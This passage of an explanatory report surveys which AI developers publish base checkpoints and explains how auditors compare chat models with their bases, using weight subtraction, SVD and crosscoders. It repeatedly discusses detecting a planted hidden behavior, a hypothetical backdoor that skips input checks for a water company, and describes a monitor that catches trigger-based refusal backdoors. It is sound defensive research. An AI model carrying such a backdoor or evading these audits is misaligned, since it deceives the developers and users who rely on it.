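| Moonshot AI | K2.5 | None (K2-Base is an ancestor) | Jan 2026 | None |
| Moonshot AI | K3 | None | Jul 2026 | None |
| Moonshot AI | K3.1 Pro | None (built on K3) | Nov 2026 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B and 30B-A3B | One for each size | Apr 2025 | None |
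| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Apr 2025 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Feb 2026 | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5, GLM-4.5-Air | One for each | Jul 2025 | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | None | Sep 2025 | None |
| Ant Group | Ling-mini-2.0 | Ling-mini-base-2.0 | Sep 2025 | After 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion tokens |
| StepFun | Step-3.5-Flash | Step-3.5-Flash-Base | Early 2026 | After mid-training |
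| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | Hunyuan-A13B-Pretrain | Jun 2025 | None |
| Baidu | ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-Base | Jun 2025 | None |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B-RL | MiMo-7B-Base | Apr 2025 | After supervised fine-tuning |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | MiMo-V2-Flash-Base | Dec 2025 | None |

Most of these files are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights. The date is when the base model was released or, where there is no base, when the developer released the chat model's weights. "None" means the developer announced nothing of the kind with the release. The table isn't complete, and Alibaba and Z.ai in particular have released newer models than the ones here.

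### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has the longest record of publishing base models for its flagships. It built five releases on V3-Base: V3, its March 2025 update, R1-Zero, R1 and R1's May 2025 update. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on about 840 billion more tokens, mainly to handle longer inputs, and published the result as V3.1-Base. After another round of pretraining, it published V3.2-Exp-Base. Of the three bases, V3.2-Exp-Base is the closest to the V3.2 chat model, so it is the appropriate one for auditing V3.2.

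In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Flash and Pro, and published a base model for each. The base models store most of their weights in an 8-bit format, while the chat versions store a large share of theirs in a 4-bit format, which complicates subtracting the base weights from the chat weights.

V4-Pro left preview in August with a new version, V4-Pro-0813. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, reports that it was first available only through an API and that the weights were later released on Hugging Face. The model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, describes the same model structure as the preview, plus a module that speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead. The card mentions no new base model, but the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 12.8 to 62.7. An auditor could reasonably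 wonder whether post-training alone produced so large a gain.

DeepSeek reported scores for V4-Pro-Base again in September, in the technical report for its next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). That report and April's model card share 15 benchmarks, and the V4-Pro-Base scores on 13 of them are identical to the decimal place. The other two scores differ slightly, but DeepSeek had changed how it prompted the model on one and how it graded the other. So DeepSeek had probably not replaced the base, though it may have reprinted its old scores. The scores also can't prove that V4-Pro-0813 came from the published base, because DeepSeek could have done more pretraining in between without releasing that checkpoint. Comparing the weights directly is a better test of whether it did.

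DeepSeek stopped publishing a base model alongside the chat model with V4.1-Flash. The technical report gives 20 benchmark scores for a V4.1-Flash-Base, so this model exists, but both the report and the release announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) link only to the chat model. Neither V4 base can replace V4.1-Flash-Base, because DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, according to the model card, which DeepInfra reproduces. V4.1-Flash also has 40 layers where V4-Pro has 61, so most of its weights have no counterpart in V4-Pro-Base to subtract.

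In the same announcement, DeepSeek said it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send requests for it to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. Anyone who has downloaded V4-Pro can keep running it, but an organization that moves to the newer model will no longer have a matching base model.

### Moonshot AI

In July 2025, Moonshot AI published K2-Base, a trillion-parameter model pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its *Kimi-K2* collection on Hugging Face also includes three chat models: K2-Instruct, a September update, and K2-Thinking, which reasons at length. The collection has no separate base for K2-Thinking, so K2-Base is the only available reference for all three.

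To make K2.5, Moonshot continued pretraining K2-Base on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text and images, about as many as it had used to train K2-Base, and did not publish the resulting checkpoint. Subtracting K2-Base from K2.5 would therefore give a difference that comes largely from pretraining. The same problem affects products built on K2.5, such as Cursor's Composer 2.5. An auditor can compare Composer 2.5 with K2.5 if Cursor allows access to the weights, but can't cleanly separate K2.5's post-training from its pretraining.

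Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists a technical report, fast attention code, a communication library and tools for running many agents among the accompanying releases, but no base model.

Moonshot then made K3.1 Pro from K3, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home. Moonshot ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas and replaced some of the layers in which each token can draw on all earlier tokens with layers that use less compute because each token draws on only a selection. The article calls K3 the foundation of the new model, which could mean the released chat model or an unpublished checkpoint from before K3's post-training. If it means the released model, an auditor can compare K3 with K3.1 Pro to study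 the later reinforcement learning, except in the replaced layers, where the weights don't correspond. In either case, the auditor still couldn't study K3's own post-training.

A comparison at this scale also requires a lot of storage and compute. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight. An auditor has to store two models of roughly that size and run both on the same text.

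### What an organization gives up by insisting on a base

For an organization that uses only models with a matching base, the best choice among DeepSeek's releases is V4-Pro-0813, which scored 12.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks for agents. V4.1-Flash scored 31.2 percent at launch. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, puts the October update at 42.3 percent, and 问舟 gives 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the gap is much smaller on easier benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where V4-Pro-0813 scored 87.9 percent and V4.1-Flash scored 90.6 percent. A company might accept the lower scores for routine coding, but probably not for its hardest work.

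The older releases do have one advantage, which is that an auditor often has several chat models from the same base. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are two chat models with the same base, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are their differences from it, then

$$\theta_B - \theta_A = (\theta_{\text{base}} + \delta_B) - (\theta_{\text{base}} + \delta_A) = \delta_B - \delta_A$$

The base cancels out of the comparison, so an auditor can study an update without having the base. V4.1-Flash also allows this. The vLLM guide describes its September and October versions as identical in architecture, configuration, tokenizer and prompt format, with only the weights changed. A company already running the September version could examine what changed before installing the October one. This kind of comparison might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy.

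Like a comparison with the base, this comparison misses anything that both versions share. What the difference means also depends on how the developer made the update. If DeepSeek started from the September chat model, the difference comes from the additional training. If it went back to the base and repeated all of post-training with better data, the difference also includes many changes that come only from having trained twice.

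### Small models and large ones

Alibaba published base checkpoints for the smaller Qwen3 models but not for Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. An auditor can get Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, which Huan and colleagues used in their study of reasoning training. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observed in 2025 that small models matter to academics who run experiments and to smaller businesses. Bases are especially useful to both groups because they are the natural starting point for training their own models.

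This also limits auditing research, because researchers mostly develop comparison methods on small models with published bases and can rarely check those methods on a developer's largest model. A method that works on Qwen3-14B may also work on the flagship, but nobody outside Alibaba can test this using the flagship's real base.

Z.ai released base models for both sizes of GLM-4.5 in July 2025, but released GLM-4.6 two months later without one. Baidu published a base model for its largest ERNIE 4.5 language model, which has 300 billion parameters, and Xiaomi published one for MiMo-V2-Flash, which is about the same size.

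### Where the developer draws the line

"Base" can refer to different points in training. Olmo 3's base, as the first section explained, comes after a mid-training phase with many instructions and worked solutions. According to Alibaba's technical report for Qwen3, the company used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens for pretraining, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. So Qwen3's base models had learned from the output of chat models before their own post-training began.

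Z.ai took its base checkpoint for GLM-4.5 from an earlier stage of training. According to the technical report, the base model had not been trained on any instruction data. Z.ai then trained it further on selected material, including instructions, so the difference between GLM-4.5 and its base should include the effects of mid-training as well as post-training.

For an auditor, an early base like GLM-4.5's is usually a better reference than a late one like Olmo 3's. If somebody hid the water company behavior among the coding instructions used in mid-training, a comparison could find it only with the early base. The early base also gives a larger difference, with more innocent changes to search through, but a longer search is a smaller problem than a stage of training that the comparison can't cover.

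The same question will come up if DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash-Base. The company filtered out much of the model-written text it considered low-value, but it added recordings of computer use to the pretraining data. The base model would therefore already have some training in agent work, the area where an auditor might most fear a hidden behavior.

StepFun published Step-3.5-Flash checkpoints from both before and after mid-training. An auditor can compare the chat model with the later checkpoint to get a smaller difference, and use the earlier one to see what mid-training added.

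### Intermediate checkpoints

Olmo 3 is the best example of a fully documented release to compare others against, because its data, code and checkpoints are public. If an Olmo model left out the input check for the water company, an auditor could test the checkpoint from each training stage to find where the behavior first appeared, then search that stage's data for the company's name.

The data and code also reduce the need to trust the developer. An outsider with enough GPUs can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next training stage and check whether the result behaves like the published model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reran OLMo 2's post-training recipe, so this is practical at least for smaller models. For V4-Pro, an auditor instead has the base model, the chat model and DeepSeek's written description of the training between them.

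Xiaomi's MiMo-7B comes closest to Olmo among the Chinese releases in the table, at least for post-training. Xiaomi published the base, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after reinforcement learning, so an auditor can split the total change in two:

$$\delta = (\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

It also published a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which helps show what the fine-tuning contributed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a similar comparison with R1, but DeepSeek trained it from V3-Base in a separate run, so it isn't an intermediate checkpoint of R1.

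Ant Group's four extra checkpoints for Ling-mini-2.0 all come from pretraining. They can help researchers find when a behavior of the base model first appeared, but they don't separate the stages of post-training. The model is also small, with 16 billion parameters.

DeepSeek could publish more checkpoints with little extra work. It trained V4.1-Flash at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for 28 trillion tokens, extended the model's context to a million tokens at 34 trillion, and finished at 45 trillion. Developers routinely save checkpoints during such runs in case something fails, and one from each of these points would give outsiders a useful history of the model's training. In May 2026, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* collection on Hugging Face contained the two bases and the two chat models but none of the specialist models that DeepSeek had used as teachers,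 any of which could have introduced a backdoor.

### Why developers publish or withhold a base

Developers have mostly documented their reasons for publishing checkpoints, rather than for withholding them. On the K2-Base model card, Moonshot AI recommends the model to researchers and builders who want "full control for fine-tuning and custom solutions". Ant Group said its extra checkpoints were meant to support deeper research and wider use. Neither company mentioned security audits. Base models' usefulness to auditors is largely unintended, which may be why developers don't seem to feel obliged to keep releasing them.

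DeepSeek gave no reason for leaving out V4.1-Flash-Base, either in its announcement or in the main discussion of the base model's results. Moonshot also released K3 without a public explanation that would settle the matter, so any account of either company's motives is a guess.

Low demand is a plausible reason for not releasing a base model. In May 2026, the V4 collection showed 2.97 million downloads for V4-Pro and 11,400 for V4-Pro-Base, a ratio of about 260 to 1. The ratio between V4-Flash and its base model was about 145 to 1. A company in a hurry might well skip a release that so few people want, although uploading one more set of files takes very little effort.

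Competition is another reason to withhold a base model. A rival with a good base can add its own post-training and sell the result without paying for pretraining. Moonshot may have become more careful about this. It released K2 under a lightly modified version of the permissive MIT license, while Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a license specific to that model. But withholding the base gives limited protection. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on K2.5, which has no published base. According to Interconnects, Skywork, a Singaporean company, stopped pretraining its own models and built a reasoning model on one of DeepSeek's distilled releases.

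Developers may also worry about misuse, since a base model has little training in refusing harmful requests. This is a weak reason to withhold the base model when the chat model's weights are public, because anyone who can fine-tune the chat model can remove many of its refusals.

Government policy doesn't explain the gaps so far. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that China's commerce ministry proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. The proposal came out in October 2026, after K3 and V4.1-Flash were released. If it becomes law and approval for open-source technology isn't automatic in practice, companies might hesitate to release anything beyond the chat model.

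A developer could also withhold a base model to hide something. An auditor should consider this possibility but give it little weight, because withholding is common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest developers withhold the base for half of their models, and developers who have planted a hidden behavior withhold it for 80 percent. A missing base then multiplies the odds of a hidden behavior by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises a 5 percent chance to about 7.8 percent.

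## What the difference in weights shows

Of the ways to compare a chat model with its base, subtracting one weight file from the other takes the least compute. The auditor loads a matrix from each file, subtracts, records a few statistics and moves on to the next pair, so even for V4-Pro, with its 1.6 trillion weights, the auditor doesn't need a machine that can run the model. Subtraction also needs no prompts. If somebody added the water company behavior after the base checkpoint, the change is somewhere in delta even if the auditor has never heard of the company, though recognizing it is hard.

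### Checking that the base is the parent

Before interpreting delta, the auditor should check that the chat model was trained from that base. Subtracting the weights is a poor test of this. Each layer computes intermediate numbers, called hidden units, between two matrix multiplications. Anyone can reorder the hidden units and rearrange both matrices to match, and the model will behave exactly as before, even though most of the weights in those matrices no longer line up with the base's.

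Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test that shuffling can't fool. They multiply the two matrices together, which adds up the contributions of all the hidden units, so the order doesn't matter. The product $M$ is a square matrix with $d$ rows. In trained models $M$ has an unusually strong diagonal component, even when the models are unrelated, so they remove it:

$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

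Here $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $I$ is the identity matrix. The similarity score is the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of $R$, averaged over the layers. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

On GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters, the score perfectly separated 21 parent-descendant pairs from 24 other pairs. The descendants included heavily pruned models and some with weights rounded to 6 bits. The score also correctly sorted ten public models with Llama 2's architecture into three descendants and seven independent models.

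Heavy retraining doesn't necessarily hide a model's ancestry either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 even after training on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2. If the weights are hard to compare, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a test of whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated control models.

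A match shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first or how much training separates them. K2.5 might well match K2-Base, despite all the pretraining in between. For the same reason, a match between V4-Pro-0813 and V4-Pro-Base wouldn't prove that DeepSeek started the August version's post-training from the published checkpoint. The auditor could also measure how far the April and August versions are from the base. A much larger distance for August would be consistent with unpublished pretraining, but also with heavier post-training.

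If the models don't match, the auditor should first check for a wrong file or a misread number format. If the mismatch is real, delta is useless and the developer should explain where the chat model came from. A mismatch isn't evidence of a backdoor, because the developer may have switched to a newer base late in the project or distilled an existing model into freshly initialized weights. Thakur and Khoury count a model distilled this way as unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. For the same reason, a match with V4-Pro-Base provides no information about the ten or more teachers whose outputs V4-Pro learned from.

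### Rounding and number formats

Weight files store numbers at limited precision, and the gaps between the available values grow with the size of the number. A weight of 0.02 lies between two powers of two, 1/64 (about 0.0156) and 1/32 (about 0.0313). An 8-bit format with three mantissa bits, the bits that set the precision, divides this range into eight steps of about 0.002.

Suppose training adds 0.00001 to a weight. The stored value changes only if the weight was within 0.00001 of a rounding boundary, which is true of about one weight in 200. That weight then jumps by 0.002, 200 times the true change, and the other 199 appear unchanged.

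| Format | Mantissa bits | Step near 0.02 | Stored values that change after an update of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 7 | 0.00012 | 1 in 12 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 3 | 0.002 | 1 in 200 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 1 | 0.008 | 1 in 800 |

These figures leave out scale factors. Real 8-bit and 4-bit files multiply each block of weights by a shared number, so the step size varies from block to block.

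This is a serious problem for V4, whose base files are mostly 8-bit. DeepSeek's model card shows that the chat files store the experts (small subnetworks inside each layer) in 4 bits and most other weights in 8 bits, as in the base. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights during post-training but rounded the experts to 4 bits whenever it ran the model, so that the model would learn to work with rounded values. An auditor can convert the 4-bit weights to 8-bit without losing anything, but can't recover the 32-bit copy.

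Rounding to 4 bits can move a weight near 0.02 by as much as 0.004, so much of the raw difference in the experts could come from rounding. The auditor can round the base's experts to 4 bits in the same way before subtracting, so that weights that training barely changed will mostly land on the same value and cancel. The auditor could instead start with the weights outside the experts, which are mostly 8-bit in both files, but they make up only about 3 percent of V4-Pro's weights.

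Moonshot also trains for low precision. The K3 launch post from Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product brand, describes training with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward, and Kimi's model card repeats this. If Moonshot publishes K3's base at higher precision, auditors will face the same problem.

### How much changed, and where

The simplest statistic is the relative size of the change in each matrix $W$:

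$$r = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $r$ is 0.02 in most layers and 0.2 in one, the auditor should look at that layer. Someone who edited a few matrices after training would probably leave a bump like this. Someone who mixed poisoned examples into ordinary fine-tuning probably wouldn't, because ordinary training changes the whole network.

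The auditor can also count how many weights changed at all. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes preference training. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of weights stayed the same. DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept 86 percent of V3-Base's weights unchanged, even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent of weights unchanged. In the two models examined layer by layer, the changes were spread fairly evenly, except that the normalization layers, which rescale activations, hardly changed.

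Mukherjee and colleagues treated any change of up to 0.00001 as no change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that a fixed cutoff is unreliable. For weights below about 0.002, for example, neighboring 16-bit values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the cutoff can miss real changes. Using a cutoff that scales with the weight, they found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, but it appears to change somewhat more of them than the fixed cutoff indicated.

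Rounding explains much of the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, training computed a nonzero adjustment for about 99 percent of the weights, yet about 99 percent of the 16-bit values stayed the same. The adjustments were too small to change them, although they could accumulate in a 32-bit copy and change the 16-bit values later. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues, so a long run may look much less sparse than a short one.

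These counts can help check a developer's account of its training. If a developer reports heavy supervised fine-tuning but 80 percent of the 16-bit weights match the base, the discrepancy needs explaining. Changes to the output head, the matrix that turns the last activations into logits, can also help. *Sparsity Curse* reports that supervised fine-tuning changed the output head substantially, while reinforcement learning did not.

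But the location of the changes is weak evidence about what the model learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that had started from the same weights and gone through reinforcement learning on different data. For pairs of these models, they took the positions in one layer that had changed in either model and calculated the share that had changed in both. The average was about 0.58 for most matrices, against roughly 0.43 expected by chance. So where the weights change depends partly on the starting model, regardless of what the training was meant to teach.

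The size of a change is an even weaker guide to behavior. Adding $\delta$ to the base and subtracting it produce changes of the same size in every layer, but if the changes are small, they push behavior in roughly opposite directions. For example, one might make the model more careful about input checks and the other less careful. Similarly, Barez and colleagues argue that finding the part of a network responsible for a behavior is a useful start but does not explain how the model produces it.

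### Changes to expert routing

V4-Pro and K3 are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, a small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. V4-Pro's routers choose 6 of 384 experts and K3's choose 16 of 896.

If one of V4-Pro's experts changed three times as much as its neighbors, and so did the router weights that score it, the auditor would know that post-training had affected this expert unusually strongly. But the auditor couldn't tell from the difference in weights whether the expert handles Python, polite refusals or code for the water company.

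The auditor should examine the routers separately, because changes in them would barely affect a statistic for the whole model. In one V4-Pro layer, the router has about 2.8 million weights and the experts have about 25 billion. Yet a tiny change in the router can have a large effect. If the experts ranked sixth and seventh score 0.410 and 0.409, a shift of 0.002 can swap them, sending the token through different weights.

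Routing can also change for innocent reasons. DeepSeek adjusts a bias for each expert during pretraining to spread work evenly, and a developer could do the same in post-training. In V4's first three layers, a fixed rule assigns the experts, so the auditor can skip the routing there. There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how much routers normally change between a base model and its chat model, so it's hard to say how much change would be suspicious.

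### Breaking the difference into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change in a matrix into a sum of simpler changes:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each term detects one pattern, $v_i$, in the layer's input and adds a corresponding pattern, $u_i$, to the output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of nonzero singular values.

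A low rank suggests that someone used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves memory by limiting each change to a few terms. Full fine-tuning uses nearly all the available terms. Mukherjee and colleagues found average ranks of 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum in four models trained with reinforcement learning. Random rounding errors alone would give nearly every term some strength, so it is more informative to check whether a few terms are much stronger than the rest.

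The auditor needs the SVD of the difference between the two models' weights. Comparing the singular values of each model's own weights would probably reveal little, since *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor in every layer.

SVD can also recover some of what rounding hides. Take a 7,168 by 3,072 expert matrix in V4-Pro and suppose, again ignoring scale factors, that all its weights are near 0.02. Rounding to 4 bits adds a typical error of about 0.0023 per weight. If the errors are independent, the strongest term they produce has a singular value of about

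$$0.0023 \times (\sqrt{7168} + \sqrt{3072}) \approx 0.32$$

If training moved every weight by an amount $t$ in one coordinated pattern, the change would be a single term of strength $t\sqrt{7168 \times 3072}$, or about $4{,}700\,t$. This matches the strongest rounding term, 0.32, when $t$ is about 0.00007, roughly a thirtieth of the typical rounding error. A coordinated change of 0.00001 per weight would still be lost in the rounding error.

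### Reading behavior from the directions

The strongest terms also give clues to what the model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan built the monitor described earlier from these terms, using the top 20 output directions $u_i$ from each of two matrices per layer.

One test model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. A single direction in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest direction in its matrix, so an auditor who looked at only the top five would have missed it.

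Their weakest result on a backdoored model was for one with several triggers, where they flagged only 67 percent of triggered completions. They blame the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary text used to set the normal range. They got a much better result with different trigger words. The water company's name could cause the same problem if ordinary users mention it often.

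The researchers also tried an open-ended audit of the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarize what those conversations had in common. For Qwen, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. So the researchers had used the weight difference to find a real habit that, as far as they knew, nobody had documented.

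Because OLMo's training data is public, the researchers could also check the directions against it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1 percent of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, yet three directions matched these prompts. No direction matched political content, which made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent. The researchers suggest that some training data may not change behavior much. The method may also have missed a change, so the absence of a direction is poor evidence that post-training didn't affect how the model handles a subject.

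The summaries also depend on what the conversations contain. If none of the million conversations mentions the water company, a direction for it might get a summary about database code.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid this dependence on finding the right text. It trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about how its own weights differ from the original's. An auditor could ask the chat model what its post-training had taught it. The answer could be wrong, so it would only be a lead, but one that named the water company would be easy to test.

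## What the difference in internal activations shows

To find out which changes matter when the model writes database code, an auditor has to run some code through both models and subtract their activations, because subtracting weights can't show this. The difference in activations shows how much post-training altered the processing of each token at each layer.

The raw difference in activations is almost impossible to interpret, because few of the numbers in an activation vector mean anything on their own. Researchers either break the vectors into parts that a person might understand or average them over many texts until a pattern appears.

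### One dictionary for two models

Researchers usually break up activations with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and ideally corresponds to a concept, such as French text or a request for a summary.

At Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this idea to pairs of models with a tool they named the crosscoder. It takes both models' activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, for the same text $x$ and computes one activity level for each latent $j$:

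$$f_j(x) = \max\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Training sets the vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activations from the same activity levels, but with a separate direction $d_j$ for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

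where each $c$ is a constant vector. Training minimizes the loss

$$L = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the activations. The last term, an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active latent in proportion to its activity and the lengths of its two directions. This keeps the number of active latents small, and $\mu$ sets the strength of this penalty.

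If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base direction for it adds cost without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that direction to zero. An auditor can therefore compare the lengths of each latent's two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

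A value of 1 means the base direction has zero length, which researchers at first took to mean that the concept was new in the chat model. A value of 0 means the reverse, and a value near 0.5 means both models use the concept about equally.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations with an assistant that behaved in ways Anthropic trains Claude to avoid. The researchers could not immediately make sense of most of the exclusive latents, and they described the work as preliminary.

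In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used activations from layer 13 of 26, a dictionary of 73,728 latents, and 100 million tokens each of web text and chat. They counted a latent as chat-only if $\Delta$ was at least 0.9, and found 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones. Other researchers had earlier trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the same pair, and it had 265 chat-only latents.

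### Why shared concepts looked new

Most of the 3,176 concepts were already in the base model, but the L1 penalty had hidden them in two ways. The figure therefore overstates how many concepts Google added in post-training.

In the first, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose that on some text the chat model's activation contains 1 unit of a concept and the base model's contains 0.3. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts that the crosscoder rebuilds for the base and chat models. With $\mu = 0.8$, training minimizes

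$$(0.3 - a)^2 + (1 - b)^2 + 0.8\,(a + b)$$

The best value of $b$ is 0.6. The best value of $a$ would be $-0.1$, but $a$ can't be negative, so training sets it to zero. The latent then looks completely new in the chat model, although the base model had almost a third as much of the concept.

The second error, Latent Decoupling, occurs because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. If a concept has an activity of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, a shared latent adds $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$ to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same directions add $2 + 2 = 4$. Splitting the concept can even require fewer latents when post-training changes where the concept appears. A dictionary that separated shared from exclusive uses would then need one latent for text where both models use the concept, one for text where only the base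 model does and one for text where only the chat model does. The crosscoder can get the same loss with just a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. The researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in nearly the same direction.

To expose these errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits each model $m$:

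$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i^{m} \right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

In the shrinkage test, $y$ is the part of the model's activation that the other latents don't explain. In the decoupling test, $y$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. In both tests, $\nu$ (nu) should be low for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for a concept that both models have to the same degree. In the example above, the shrinkage test gives $\nu = 0.3$.

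The researchers accepted a latent as chat-specific only if it scored below 0.2 for shrinkage and below 0.5 for decoupling. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both thresholds. The latents that missed the thresholds by the most were also the hardest to interpret, which may explain some of the confusing latents in the Claude experiment.

### The chat-only concepts that survived

Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents to an average of 100 per token. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, the crosscoder keeps the 100,000 strongest activations and sets the others to zero. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so there is no pressure to shrink a useful base direction to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept, because two latents would use two of the available places on a token where one would do.

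| Latents in the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents passed Latent Scaling. The 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ in the new crosscoder also included more chat-specific latents than the old set did, at every cutoff the researchers used. The drop from 3,176 to 134 therefore does not mean that BatchTopK found fewer real differences. The result of the comparison was the same on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

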